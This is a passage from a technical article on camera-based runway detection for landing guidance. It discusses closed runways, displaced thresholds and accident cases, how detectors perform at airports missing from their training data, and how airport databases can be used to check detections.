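LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover a 60-degree field of view. On a three-degree approach, an 18.3-metre numeral appears about half a pixel tall from one nautical mile before the threshold. At 280 metres, where the collection's approach segment ends, it is about four pixels tall. A camera with four times as many pixels across the same view would show the numeral two pixels tall at one nautical mile, still too few to tell an L from an R.

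A system could therefore use the number to confirm its choice of runway late in the approach, but not to guide that choice from the start. Rubber, snow or darkness can hide the number completely. Thousands of airports share 36 possible numbers, so a runway at the wrong airport may have the expected one. Daedalean's system instead identifies runways by comparing their positions with surveyed coordinates, a method that has its own weaknesses.

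### Asking the pilot

Balduzzi and colleagues say that a production version for pilot assistance would show all the runways it detected and ask the pilot to confirm the target. This would add the clearance, which the camera lacks, but also the pilot's expectations. Late at night and after more than 19 hours awake, the Air Canada captain would have had to notice that the box on the screen was not around the strip he had chosen.

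There is also little time to reconsider. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner, an aircraft would take 44 seconds to cross the whole stretch in which Daedalean's system gives guidance. At San Francisco, the first officer spent part of the final approach looking down at charts and settings.

A warning that interrupts the pilot may work better than a question. The NTSB recommended a cockpit system for airliners that sounds an alert when the aircraft is not lined up with a runway, and a simulation indicated that such a system could have helped the Air Canada crew notice their error earlier. This alert would not have sounded at JFK and Branson, where the pilots had lined up with real runways. The NTSB also described a stricter system that checks alignment with the specific runway in the clearance. Someone has to enter that clearance correctly, and a misheard "left" would make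 the system check alignment with the wrong runway.

### Alerts in the control tower

Since 2024, the FAA has been giving controllers a tool called Approach Runway Verification, which sounds an alarm and displays a warning if an arriving aircraft is lined up with the wrong surface. The tool is part of the FAA's existing flight-tracking system, so aircraft need no new equipment. It can warn of approaches to taxiways, closed runways and wrong airports, and the FAA can adapt the alerts to each airport's layout and arrival routes. One of the first locations on the FAA's list for the tool was M. Graham Clark Downtown, the airport where the Southwest crew landed by mistake.

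The tool does not depend on what the camera or the pilot sees, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason. Its main weakness is delay, because the controller has to notice the alert, decide and speak, and then the crew has to react. At San Francisco, the controller ordered the A320 to go around ten seconds after the first radio call from the taxiway, and by then the aircraft was already climbing.

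An earlier alert would have left a larger safety margin. The aircraft lined up with the taxiway 95 seconds before it passed over the first waiting airliner. The controller saw its symbol slightly to the right of 28R on his display but was not concerned, because that was normal for this approach. An automatic alert has the same difficulty distinguishing an error from a normal approach. If it sounds early, it will also sound for aircraft that are about to correct their course, but waiting until the error is certain will use up much of the 95 seconds.

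According to SKYbrary's *Approach Runway Verification (ARV)*, the tool was in use at dozens of US airports in September 2025, and the FAA was aiming for more than 500. Even then, most of the country's roughly 5,000 public airports would lack it, including many of the small ones for which Daedalean designed its system. An aircraft without a pilot would also need some way to receive a spoken order and act on it.

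## Closed runways, construction and displaced thresholds

Airports close runways for resurfacing and other work, or keep part of a runway open and move its threshold along the pavement. Either change can take effect overnight and leave the pavement and most of the paint as they were. A detector could therefore locate a runway correctly, and a database check could confirm which runway it is, even when that runway is closed to landings.

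### Closure crosses and announcements

A large cross on the pavement means a runway is closed. American airports use yellow crosses, while the ICAO scheme uses white ones on runways. For a temporary closure, the FAA (2023) calls for a cross only at each end of the runway. Airports may use a raised, lighted cross instead, like the one on San Francisco's closed runway in 2017. For a permanent closure, the airport also removes the threshold, number and touchdown markings and repeats the cross along the runway. *Closed Hazardous And Other Area Markings*, part of a US Navy manual, specifies crosses no more than 305 metres apart, each 18.3 metres long with arms 3 metres wide.

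ICAO's Annex 14 requires the cross for a permanent closure but only recommends it for a temporary one. Airports may leave it out when the closure is short and air traffic control gives pilots adequate warning. The FAA likewise tells pilots that they may see no visual indication of a temporary closure, depending on the reason for the closure, how long it lasts, the layout of the airfield and the hours of any control tower.

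Pilots therefore also have to check announcements, mainly NOTAMs, which are official notices of temporary changes. Many airports also broadcast a recorded message (ATIS) that includes the runways in use. For construction that lasts months, the authorities may publish a revised chart or a supplement with a drawing.

The cross that marks a closed runway is sometimes optional, so some closed runways look exactly like open ones, and no amount of training could enable a detector to recognise them all.

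### What a camera sees of a closed runway

A temporary closure usually leaves the threshold stripes, centreline and aiming point in place. *TM 5-823-4*, a US military manual, specifies that the closure cross goes over the runway number, but a camera can read the number only from close by anyway.

The cross is hard to see for the same reason. Painted as an X at the size given in the Navy manual, it covers about 15 metres of pavement in each direction. On a 45-metre runway seen from a three-degree approach, it would be about 14 pixels wide in Daedalean's crop but less than one pixel high. The detector works on the full camera image, but foreshortening flattens the cross there too. Temporary crosses can be smaller, and the military manual lets crews make them from standard 1.2 by 2.4 metre sheets of plywood. A raised cross avoids the problem because it stands upright. A 3-metre one would look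 as tall as a flat marking 57 metres long.

A closed runway can still look open to pilots, as two landings show. In 2018, an Airbus A320neo landed at Malé in the Maldives on a new runway that had not yet opened. According to the trade news site FlightGlobal, the inquiry found that its markings were "brighter and more conspicuous" than those of the runway in use, and that its threshold was closer to the approaching aircraft. The airport had not removed the ordinary markings as required, and the closure markings did not fully meet ICAO's recommendations. The fresh paint and nearer threshold would probably also make the closed runway easier for a network to find.

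At Menorca in 2011, a regional jet landed on runway 01L, which the airport had closed and marked with ten white crosses. The crew said no such markings were visible. The runway in use that day, 01R, normally served only as a taxiway, according to AeroInside's *Air Nostrum CRJ2 at Menorca on Apr 9th 2011*. A network that had learned to treat taxiways as background might have missed the open runway and detected the closed one.

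### How airports mark a displaced threshold

At a permanently displaced threshold, American airports paint a white bar across the runway, with a row of arrowheads just before it and white arrows along the centreline leading up to it. Aircraft may take off from the pavement before the bar but may not land there. A network that mistook the start of the pavement for the threshold would measure from the wrong place, even though the markings were correct.

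Temporary displacements are less uniform. The British accident investigator AAIB (2010) reports that during resurfacing at the Greek airport of Chania, the new threshold had its own threshold lights, side lights and PAPI approach-angle lights. Under ICAO's general rule, the airport should also hide the old markings before the new threshold, except the centreline, which it should turn into arrows.

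Airports do not always have to cover the permanent markings on a closed part of a runway. SKYbrary's *B738, Perth Australia, 2008* explains that Perth did not have to cover its threshold and touchdown markings in 2008 because works closed part of the runway only between 07:30 and 17:00 each day. The airport marked the closed part with four 6-metre crosses, which the crew of a Boeing 737 said they had missed on their first approach and seen "too late" on their second. The permanent threshold markings looked the same throughout the day, but they were correct only when the full runway was open.

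### A threshold moved by 300 metres

Suppose an airport displaces a threshold by 300 metres and leaves the main markings unchanged. Daedalean's extractor would probably locate the old threshold, so the system would calculate an aiming point 300 metres short of the correct one. On a three-degree approach, the calculated path would run parallel to the correct path and below it by

300 m × tan 3° ≈ 16 m

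An aircraft aiming 300 metres beyond a threshold should cross about 16 metres above that threshold. In this case, the path would meet the pavement at the new threshold. The wheels hang below the camera, so they would touch down before it, on the part of the runway closed to landing.

The system's other information might not reveal the error. The outline on the display would fit the old threshold exactly, and the four networks could agree closely because the old markings were clear. If the database still contained the old coordinates, a comparison with satellite navigation would not show the error either.

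Construction work often displaces a threshold by much more than 300 metres. The table shows the same calculation for the displacements at two airports where crews landed short, Dubrovnik in 2018 and Cairns in 2020, assuming that the software follows the old markings and aims 300 metres beyond the old threshold.

| Displacement | Path too low by | Where the path meets the pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m (example) | 16 m | At the new threshold |
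| 1,745 m (Dubrovnik) | 91 m | 1,445 m before it |
| 1,856 m (Cairns) | 97 m | 1,556 m before it |

A temporary PAPI set up for the new threshold could expose the error. With the usual steps of a third of a degree between its units, the crew of an aircraft on the path in the 300-metre example would see three red lights and one white from about 5.3 kilometres before the PAPI, and four red lights from 1.8 kilometres. But the lights have to be bright enough. In 2005, the crew of an Airbus A340 landed short of a displaced threshold at Perth in good daylight, although they knew about the displacement. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) concluded that the threshold markings were not clear enough to the crew and that the dim setting of the temporary PAPI probably contributed.

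The opposite mismatch, where the new markings are correct but the database is outdated, would do less harm in Daedalean's design. The pose calculation uses the runway's width, not its coordinates, so the distance to the new threshold would still be correct. The software might fail to match the runway with its database entry, but then it would give no guidance.

### A landing on a closed runway at Temora

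On 21 October 2021, the pilot of a Cessna Citation Mustang planned to refuel at Temora, a small airport in New South Wales. Before departure he read the NOTAMs and dismissed one about the closure of runway 18 because he expected to land on runway 05. He changed his plan in flight, did not check the NOTAMs again, and landed on the closed runway. ATSB's *Closed runway landing highlights importance of checking NOTAMS, aerodrome unserviceability markings* (2022) found that the runway did not have the required number of cones and crosses.

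According to the ATSB's final report, the closed runway was still available as a taxiway, so an aircraft on it would not have shown that it was open for landing. If the missing crosses would have been the only visual difference between a closed runway and an open one, more training would not help a detector tell them apart.

### A landing short of the threshold at Cairns

Shortly after midnight on 9 July 2020, a Beechcraft 200 of the Royal Flying Doctor Service approached Cairns with two patients on board. The runway was closed at night for works, but the service could use part of it by prior arrangement. To allow this, the airport had displaced the threshold of runway 15 by 1,856 metres.

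An airport safety officer had parked a car with its headlights pointing at a line of reflective cones, which marked the limit of the works. From the air, the cones looked like a row of lights across the runway, and the crew took them for the displaced threshold. According to ATSB's *Ambiguous temporary airport works lighting contributes to night landing runway undershoot*, the crew could not tell the real threshold lights from the taxiway lights that were still on. The aircraft passed over the cones, landed short of the real threshold and hit a temporary runway end light the crew had not seen.

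The cones could also mislead an extractor, much as an approach-light crossbar could, because at night a threshold looks like a bright line across the runway. Daedalean's system is limited to daytime, but it could still mistake barriers or fresh paint at the edge of a works area for a threshold.

### Why an announcement may not be enough

The crew at Cairns knew that the threshold was displaced. At Auckland in 2004, air traffic control repeatedly warned the crew of a Boeing 777, but they still landed short of a displaced threshold, in an area where people could have been working. According to New Zealand's accident investigator, TAIC, a work party had stayed clear only because the approaching aircraft looked low.

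Take-offs can go wrong for similar reasons. In September 2023, when works had shortened runway 34 at Melbourne by 1,568 metres, two airliners lifted off beyond its temporary end, eleven days apart, according to ATSB's *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025). The first passed 7 metres above work vehicles. The airport then sent airlines a safety alert, but the second aircraft passed less than 5 metres above the site, as ATSB's *Flight crews unaware of shortened runway before taking off over Melbourne Airport* reports. In 2000, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 747 taking off at Taipei struck construction equipment on a runway closed for works, and 83 people died.

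### NOTAMs as an input to the software

Software could read every NOTAM for an airport and check again whenever the destination or runway changed. At Temora, this would have produced a warning when the pilot changed his plan. A closure is also fairly simple to process. The notice contains the airport, the start and end times and any daily hours, so the software only has to find the runway and mark it unavailable at those times.

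A displacement takes more work, because the details are usually in free text. The software has to extract the distance and the runway end, then calculate the new threshold's coordinates. In 2018, an L-410 landed on the closed part of Dubrovnik's runway. According to SKYbrary's *L410, Dubrovnik Croatia, 2018*, the captain had read the NOTAMs and noted that the runway was shorter, but missed the displaced threshold. AeroInside's *Van L410 at Dubrovnik on Nov 29th 2018* reports that 1,425 metres of runway remained. A program that extracted only that length could make the same mistake, because the length doesn't show which end is closed.

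It could also apply the displacement to the wrong end. At Yerevan, the crew of a Mahan Air A310 wrongly believed that the threshold ahead of them was displaced and delayed their touchdown. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft overran the far end of the available runway, which was the end with the displaced threshold for landings in the opposite direction.

Daedalean's database would need extra fields for this information, since its entries do not record whether a runway is open. Even with all of those fields, the database would be only as accurate as the latest notice the aircraft had received. If a controller closed a runway during the approach, someone would still have to tell the pilot or the software.

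### What developers have tested

Balduzzi and colleagues limit the system's use to "active" runways and require it to reject closed ones, but they do not appear to have tested this requirement. None of the runways they list for the Florida flights is closed, and their list of properties that the training data should cover omits closures and displaced thresholds.

They argue that, because the software matches detections with the database, false detections can occur only close to a real runway. This matching does not filter out a closed runway, which is still at the location listed in the database. A visual test could check whether the detector rejects runways marked with crosses, but meeting the full requirement also takes information from outside the image, because some closed runways have no crosses.

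The public image collections contain little material for even the visual test. The first LARD collection is mostly synthetic and includes only 103 real images, which Ducoffe and colleagues annotated by hand. Bougacha and colleagues compare LARD 2.0 with two other collections, BARS and RLD, whose images come wholly or mainly from the flight simulator X-Plane. BARS labels runways and their markings pixel by pixel, but none of the four collections appears to label closed runways or temporarily displaced thresholds. Nobody appears to have published a detector's results on either.

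The training data may include some closed runways by accident. If a satellite photographed an airport during construction, an approach image made from that photograph could show closure crosses or a half-finished surface. A label calculated from stored coordinates would still mark the runway as ordinary, and training on it would teach the network to accept closed runways.

A developer could test this more deliberately in a simulator. X-Plane's airport files include a displacement for each runway end, so the developer could render the same approach with the threshold moved by 100, 300 and 1,000 metres. Rendering each version with and without the old stripes would show whether the network locates the old threshold or the displaced one. The developer could also add crosses of different sizes to find the distance at which a detector starts to reject the runway.

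## How detectors perform at airports they were not trained on

A new airport usually differs from the training airports in several ways at once. Testing a network there measures the combined effect of these differences but doesn't show which one caused an error.

### Three ways to hold back test images

Suppose a developer has recorded 20 approaches at each of 10 airports and wants to keep a tenth of the images for testing. The developer could pick images at random from all 200 approaches, hold back two whole approaches at each airport, or hold back one airport entirely. The test sets would be about the same size, but their results would mean different things.

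If the test images were chosen at random, about 99 per cent of them would have the image taken just before or after in the training set. At 70 knots and six images a second, the aircraft would move only six metres between consecutive images, so a network could score well by memorising the neighbouring image.

Holding out approaches removes these near-copies, but the test images still show the same pavement, paint and trees as the training images. To test the network on a new place, the developer has to leave an entire airport out of training, including every runway there and any simulated images of the airport.

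Paul and colleagues built small networks that estimate an aircraft's position on the runway after touchdown, and tested them on 26,396 images. All of these images show the runway used for training, so even with this many images, the scores are almost no evidence of how the networks would perform at a second airport.

### Daedalean's errors on known and unknown runways

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the extractor's errors on random images, held-out approaches and excluded runways. The table gives the errors partway through training, after 275 passes through the data. The threshold distance is measured in the image from the vanishing point to the threshold. The last column gives the 95th-percentile error for each set of images.

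| Images held back | Height of vanishing point, median error | Angle between runway edges, median error | Threshold distance, median error | Threshold distance, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 1.6 px | 0.4° | 1.6 px | 18.3 px |
| Approaches at Buochs | 1.0 px | 0.5° | 1.1 px | 31.9 px |
| Approaches at Valkaria, Florida | 1.3 px | 0.4° | 1.8 px | 12.9 px |
| Approaches at Brno | 6.2 px | 0.9° | 5.8 px | 51.6 px |
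| All approaches to certain runways | 16.8 px | 1.7° | 17.3 px | 312.5 px |

The median error in threshold distance was almost 11 times as large on the excluded runways as on random images. However, the random images were nearly identical to training images as well as showing known runways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar runway. Held-out approaches are a fairer baseline because they are also new recordings. The median error on the excluded runways was 16 times that on held-out approaches at Buochs, 10 times that at Valkaria and 3 times that at Brno. The 95th percentile of the error was 6 to 24 times as high.

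The range is wide because Brno was difficult even though the network had trained on it. Some runways are evidently harder than others, so some of the error on the excluded runways may not be due to their being new. Distance could also have contributed, since Balduzzi and colleagues found some of the network's worst errors at very long distances, where the runway is small and blurred and its edges look almost parallel. A developer could separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty by training a second network with some approaches to the excluded runways, then testing both networks on the remaining approaches to those runways.

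The set of images from the excluded runways is also small, at roughly 2,000. An approach lasts about 90 seconds, so if the set includes every image from each approach, it covers fewer than four complete approaches. The result is clear evidence of a problem on those runways, but weak evidence of how large the problem is on others.

### What the network got wrong

In every row of the table, the median error in threshold distance is close to the error in the height of the vanishing point, probably because the distance is measured from that point, so misplacing it changes the distance by a similar amount. The network therefore seems to have located the threshold fairly well on the excluded runways but misplaced the point where the runway's edges would meet. A new airport can change the length of the edges and the skyline, which the network may use to find that point.

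The effect on guidance depends on the distance to the runway. If the errors are in pixels of the 128-pixel crop, the threshold of a 1,000-metre runway seen from one nautical mile on a three-degree approach would be about 122 pixels below the vanishing point. An error of 17.3 pixels would then change the calculated approach angle by about 0.4 degrees, compared with 0.03 degrees for the median error at Buochs. An error of 312.5 pixels, more than twice the width of the crop, would make the resulting pose useless.

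The edges of a 30-metre-wide runway appear to converge at about 17 degrees when seen from 100 metres above it. If the crop keeps the image's proportions, an error of 1.7 degrees in that angle would change the calculated height by about a tenth. Balduzzi and colleagues say the larger errors in this angle need further analysis because the pose is fairly sensitive to it.

On the excluded runways, the errors also varied more and were no longer centred on zero. Daedalean's Kalman filter can smooth out errors that change from image to image, but an error in the same direction throughout an approach would pass into the guidance. The network's estimates of its own uncertainty were also less reliable there.

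Balduzzi and colleagues blamed memorization of the training runways and suggested collecting data on more runways, simplifying the network or altering the training images more strongly. Another possible explanation is that Daedalean's 14 airports did not cover enough kinds of runway. A simpler network would do little to fix that, but data from more runways would help in either case.

### Seven approaches to Vero Beach

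The March 2021 test flights gave a more favourable impression. At Vero Beach, which was not in the training data, the system performed well on all three approaches to runway 12R, despite severe glare from the sun in the camera's view and hard turns that the pilot made on the second approach to test it. On runway 12L, guidance was good on only two of the four approaches because of the parallel runway.

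These flight results are compatible with the large errors on the excluded runways, because the errors in the table are for single images, while the guidance in flight was filtered. Balduzzi and colleagues also compared the guidance with fairly coarse GPS positions, to which they assigned an uncertainty of 10 metres. At one nautical mile, a height error of 10 metres changes the approach angle by 0.3 degrees, so an error of 0.4 degrees, as in the example above, would barely exceed the uncertainty of the reference.

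Vero Beach may also have been an easy choice of new airport, because it is on the same stretch of the Florida coast as Sebastian and Valkaria, where Daedalean had collected training images. An airport in a desert or an Alpine valley would have been a harder test.

The network did not learn during the flights, so repeated approaches could not improve its performance. The repeated approaches showed how it performed with different light, flight paths and turns at one new airport. One approach to each of seven new airports would have shown much more about how performance varies between airports.

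### Detection at half of 260 airports

LARD 2.0 offers a much larger test. Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough satellite imagery. These airports have about 980 runways. They planned 30 views of each runway in each of five image sources, and about 110,000 images remained after they removed the unusable ones.

The main detector, which uses the common YOLOv8 design, reached an mAP50 of 0.967 at the half of the airports held out from training. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of runways found with the share of boxes that are correct. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50% of the total area the two boxes cover. The score fell to 0.812 when the required overlap was 75%, and averaged 0.697 over ten required overlaps from 50% to 95%. The detector therefore found most runways but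 often placed the box imprecisely.

In a design like Daedalean's, an imprecise box does not necessarily cause a wrong pose, because the crop extends well beyond the box and Daedalean varied the runway's position within the crop during training. But a high detection score does not indicate how well the next network would measure the runway's edges and vanishing point, and Daedalean's large errors on excluded runways came from that later step.

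The result is good evidence that runway detection can carry over to unfamiliar major airports. It doesn't show how much performance the detector loses there, because Bougacha and colleagues report no comparable score for new images of the training airports. Lindén and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply at airports other than Lisbon, but their detectors were trained only on Lisbon, while the LARD 2.0 detector was trained on about 130 airports. The number of training airports may explain much of the difference in results, although the two studies also used different networks and images.

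### What the score can hide

A detector can have a high average score and still fail completely at a few airports. If each of 130 airports had the same number of runways in the test images, the detector could miss every runway at four of them, find all the others without a false detection, and still score about 0.97. An airline flying to one of those four airports would need that airport's own score. Developers who publish an average could also publish the lowest scores and name the airports.

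A detector can also produce many extra boxes without lowering its score much, if it gives them less confidence than the correct ones. Bougacha and colleagues counted 80,002 boxes on test images with 61,788 labelled runways, including runways just outside the operational design domain, so at least 18,214 boxes were duplicates, false detections or runways without a label. A landing system needs a minimum confidence for displaying a runway, and the published score doesn't show how many wrong boxes would remain above that limit.

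The choice of airports also made the test easier. Bougacha and colleagues removed airports with badly pixelated images, and later rejected individual images with missing or heavily degraded markings. They attribute these defects to the image sources, but a runway with worn paint could look similar and be removed too. Busy airports also tend to have long, well-marked runways. The collection therefore provides little evidence about the small airports that lack landing aids and would benefit most from a camera-based system.

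All the images are synthetic. In Daedalean's tests on randomly selected images, the median error in threshold distance was 0.8 pixels for synthetic images and 1.6 for real ones. Some of this difference probably comes from the labels, since a simulator provides the runway's exact position, while a person marking a photograph makes small mistakes. Even so, a score on synthetic images may not hold for a real camera.

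### New airports in unfamiliar images

Bougacha and colleagues also tested how much the source of the images matters. They trained eleven detectors of the same design: five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five sources. They tested all eleven at the held-out airports.

The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of those airports but poorly on images from the other four sources. The researchers suggest it had become too specialized in the simulator's runway models and textures. The detectors trained only on ArcGIS or Bing Maps, which both lay satellite photographs over the terrain, transferred fairly well to each other's images. Google Earth Studio, which combines satellite photographs with three-dimensional scenery, was the best single source. Training on all five gave the best average result.

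An airport can therefore be new to the detector but still look familiar. If a simulator draws many runways with the same pavement texture, the detector will have seen that texture before it reaches a held-out airport, which may partly explain a high score within one simulator. This experiment did not include images from a real camera, which would be yet another source.

The first LARD collection separates the two problems more clearly. It contains 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways at 16 airports, and 2,221 synthetic test images of 79 runways at 40 other airports. That is about 451 images per runway for training and 28 for testing. Ducoffe and colleagues wanted a few hundred training images per runway because thousands would be too alike and a few dozen would include too few unusual positions.

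The paper defines one task in which the detector is tested on synthetic images of runways that were absent from training, so the location changes but the image source stays the same. In another, the detector trains on synthetic images and has to find five training runways in real images, so only the source changes. A developer could use these tasks to measure each effect separately. The paper presents the tasks and data but no detector scores.

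According to Bougacha and colleagues, the developers of YOLO-RWY, a runway detector, report significant gains on LARD's synthetic images and on its ordinary and difficult real ones. The synthetic test images show airports excluded from training. Real images of runways absent from training differ from the training images in both location and source, so either difference could cause a poor score. A gain over another detector on the same images also doesn't show how much worse either detector performs at a new airport.

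### Real images from eight unseen airports

*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), a study with Airbus researchers, is the best published test of detection on real images from several held-out airports. The team had real images from 27 airports in the United States. They trained on only 1,000 of these, from 19 airports, because images of the same airport were so similar. They tested on 200 daytime and 200 night images from the other eight airports, and also excluded those airports from the synthetic training images.

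The table shows average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. Like the 0.697 in LARD 2.0, it is an average over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Training images | Test by day | Test at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 synthetic, by day | 59.0 | – |
| Both of the above | 65.3 | – |
| 10,000 synthetic, half by day and half at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| 1,000 real by day, plus 10,000 synthetic by day and night | 66.8 | 43.4 |

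Adding synthetic images improved the daytime score by 6.7 points over training on real images alone. The synthetic set had about ten times as many airports as the real one (199 versus 19) and ten times as many images, so either the greater variety of places or the larger number of images may have helped. Repeating the test with 10,000 synthetic images of only those 19 airports could show which mattered.

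Training on synthetic images alone worked about as well as training on real ones alone. Chigot and colleagues think this may be because the network had already learned from ordinary photographs before its runway training. They also tried a method meant to make the network represent real and synthetic runways in the same way, which raised the daytime score from 66.8 to 67.5 when night images were included. With only eight test airports, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

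Night images from the same eight airports were much harder. The detector trained only on real daytime images lost 43 points, and adding synthetic night images to the training data recovered about 28 of them. None of the detectors had trained on real night images, so synthetic images can help with a condition that the real training data lack, even at a new airport.

These scores also have no baseline from airports the detector was trained on, so it is unclear from a score of 58.6 how much worse it did at the new airports, if at all. Errors in the test labels may also have lowered the score. Chigot and colleagues calculated the labels automatically from GPS positions, and a slightly misplaced label makes even a perfect box fail the stricter overlap requirements. The results are therefore best for comparing training methods, and are not directly comparable with those from LARD 2.0.

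### Why airports are the sample

To estimate how often a system will fail at new airports, a developer has to count airports. Suppose that it fails at a share p of all the airports where operators might use it, and the developer draws n of them at random for testing. The chance of drawing no failing airport is

(1 − p)^n

If none of the n airports fails, the developer can rule out values of p that would make such a lucky draw less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value that remains is the 95 per cent upper bound:

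p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Airports tested, none failing | Share of all airports that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3 divided by n. The values 8, 40 and 130 are the numbers of held-out airports in the study by Chigot and colleagues, the synthetic part of the first LARD collection, and LARD 2.0, respectively. None of these sources reports that every airport passed, so the bounds are the best that tests of those sizes could have achieved. One failure among 130 airports raises the upper bound from 2.3 to 3.6 per cent, and one among 10 raises it from 26 to 39 per cent.

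The calculation assumes a very large number of airports. Airbus aircraft use roughly 4,000. With a fixed list of that size, a developer who never tested the same airport twice would still need to test about 2,100 of them, more than half, to reach a bound of 0.1 per cent.

It also assumes that the developer has defined failure in advance and can recognise it. One successful approach is not enough to pass an airport, because the same formula applies to approaches. After 20 successful approaches under randomly chosen conditions, the system could still fail on up to 14 per cent of approaches to that airport. Testing 130 airports with 20 approaches each would take 2,600 in total, which is feasible in a simulator but would be a huge flight-test programme.

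Random selection is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Daedalean did not choose Vero Beach at random, and LARD 2.0 covers only busy airports with good satellite images. Even a perfect result on LARD 2.0 would give a bound for similar airports, not for grass strips or small regional runways. A developer could divide the intended airports into groups, for example by region and runway type, and draw some from each. This would make the overall result more balanced, but a separate bound for each group would require enough airports in that group.

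### How much extra images help

More images of the same airports do help to estimate a detector's average score, but the benefit soon levels off. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give an equally precise average. For k airports with m images each, it is

n_eff = k × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the errors on two images of the same airport. If ρ is 0, errors on images of the same airport are no more alike than errors on images of different airports, and the effective sample size is the total number of images. If ρ is 1, all images of an airport give the same result, and the effective sample size is the number of airports, k. Adding more images of the same airports can never raise the effective sample size above k ÷ ρ.

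If ρ is 0.1, the 200 daytime test images from eight airports have an effective sample size of about 59. Doubling the number of images at the same airports would raise it to only 68, while adding eight more airports with 25 images each would raise it to 118. With the same ρ, the roughly 55,000 test images from 130 airports in LARD 2.0 would have an effective sample size of about 1,270.

The value of 0.1 is an illustration, because none of these studies reports ρ. A developer could estimate ρ by comparing how much errors vary between airports with how much they vary within each one. Daedalean's median error in threshold distance was five times as large at Brno as at Buochs, which suggests differences between airports are not negligible.

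Airports in the same country can also resemble one another, since they may share a marking standard, a climate and a style of construction. Testing ten of them is therefore less informative than testing ten in different countries. A developer could treat each country as a cluster and apply the same formula again.

A small collection can provide more held-out airports than a single split does. With images from 14 airports, a developer could train the network 14 times, each time leaving out a different airport and testing on it. If all 14 passed, the upper bound would be 19 per cent. Strictly, this would test the training method, because each result comes from a slightly different network and the final one, trained on all 14 airports, could not be tested on an unseen airport from the collection.

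## Airport databases as a guide and a check

An airport that is missing from a network's training images may still be in the aircraft's database. The software can then predict where the runway should be before it enters the camera's view, and compare that prediction with the network's output.

### What the database holds

Daedalean's database needs only a name, the coordinates of both ends, a width and a slope for each runway. An airport mapping database covers the whole airport. According to ArcGIS, a mapping software package, it stores features as points, lines and polygons, with attributes such as surface type and runway slope. For example, it might store a threshold as a point, a taxiway guidance line as a line and a parking stand as a polygon. Software could use the surface type, which Daedalean's entries lack, to rule out a grass or gravel runway before the approach begins.

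The main standard for content and accuracy is called DO-272 in the United States and ED-99 in Europe. RTCA's *User Requirements for Aerodrome Mapping Information* (2015) is the current American edition. The European standards body EUROCAE publishes the counterpart, ED-99D, and plans a successor for June 2029.

Another pair of standards, DO-200B and ED-76A, covers the processing of data between the survey and the aircraft. Balduzzi and colleagues specify a database processed to these standards, though EUROCAE replaced ED-76A with ED-76B in 2024. Processing checks can detect that a number changed on its way to the aircraft, but not that the surveyor measured the wrong line or that the airport has since moved its markings.

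The industry standard has three accuracy classes, fine, medium and coarse, each with its own numerical limits. According to EUROCONTROL's *General requirements*, a guide from the European air traffic organisation, ICAO's Annex 14 mentions only fine and medium, and ICAO's accuracy requirements mostly correspond to fine. ICAO recommends mapping data for airports that international flights use regularly. Many small airfields may therefore have no such data, although a short database entry like Daedalean's needs much less information.

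Authorities bring most planned changes into force on common dates 28 days apart, under a system called AIRAC, so that all users switch together. EUROCONTROL's *Applicability of Metadata Requirements* lists a data set's validity and whether it is an AIRAC update among the details providers must state. ICAO's rule on reissuing data sets covers permanent changes and temporary ones that last at least three months. A threshold displaced for six weeks may therefore appear in a NOTAM but not in the database.

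### Predicting where the runway will appear

To predict a runway corner's place in the image, the software needs the corner's surveyed coordinates and the aircraft's approximate position and attitude. It subtracts the aircraft's position from the corner's and rotates the result to match the direction of the camera. This gives the corner's distance Z ahead of the camera, its distance X to the right of the camera's axis and its distance Y below it. The corner should then appear at

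u = f × X ÷ Z and v = f × Y ÷ Z

where u and v are pixels to the right of the image centre and below it, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For the 1,024-pixel, 60-degree camera of LARD 2.0, f is 512 ÷ tan 30°, or about 887.

When an aircraft with this camera is one nautical mile from a runway 45 metres wide and 2,500 metres long, on a three-degree approach, the runway fills about 22 by 27 pixels. If the aircraft's estimated position is accurate to within 10 metres in each direction and its attitude to within one degree, the runway's predicted place in the image is off by at most about 20 pixels either way. The detector would then have to search only 0.4 per cent of the image, so a river or highway elsewhere in the view could no longer cause a false detection.

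Balduzzi and colleagues describe a looser version of this. The software uses the database and a rough pose from satellite navigation and inertial sensors to check whether a runway could be in view. Once it has matched a detection with a database entry, the database also provides the runway width and slope needed to calculate the pose.

If the search is narrowed using a rough position that is badly wrong, the runway lies outside the search area and the detector cannot find it. Narrowing the search also weakens the later check, because anything the detector finds in so small an area, even a road, will be close to the predicted place.

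### Comparing the detection with the survey

The same projection can serve as a check on a detector that has searched the whole image. The software subtracts the predicted position of a corner from the detected one and divides the mismatch by the uncertainty expected when everything works:

D = √((Δu ÷ σ_u)² + (Δv ÷ σ_v)²)

Δu and Δv are the sideways and vertical mismatches in pixels, and σ_u and σ_v are their standard deviations. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, D exceeds 3.7 for one correct detection in a thousand. The software could reject any detection above this limit. A lower limit would catch more wrong detections but also reject more correct ones.

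Each standard deviation combines several sources of error by adding their squares and taking the square root. The table gives an example for the LARD 2.0 camera at one nautical mile. The 10-metre figure is the uncertainty Balduzzi and colleagues assigned to their GPS positions, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Source of error | Size | Effect in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | 10 m | 4.8 px |
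| Aircraft attitude | 0.2° | 3.1 px |
| Detector | – | 1.0 px |
| Surveyed coordinates | 1 m | 0.5 px |
| Combined | – | 5.8 px |

The limit is then 3.7 × 5.8, or about 22 pixels. How well this works depends on the fault:

| Fault, seen from one nautical mile | Mismatch | Result |
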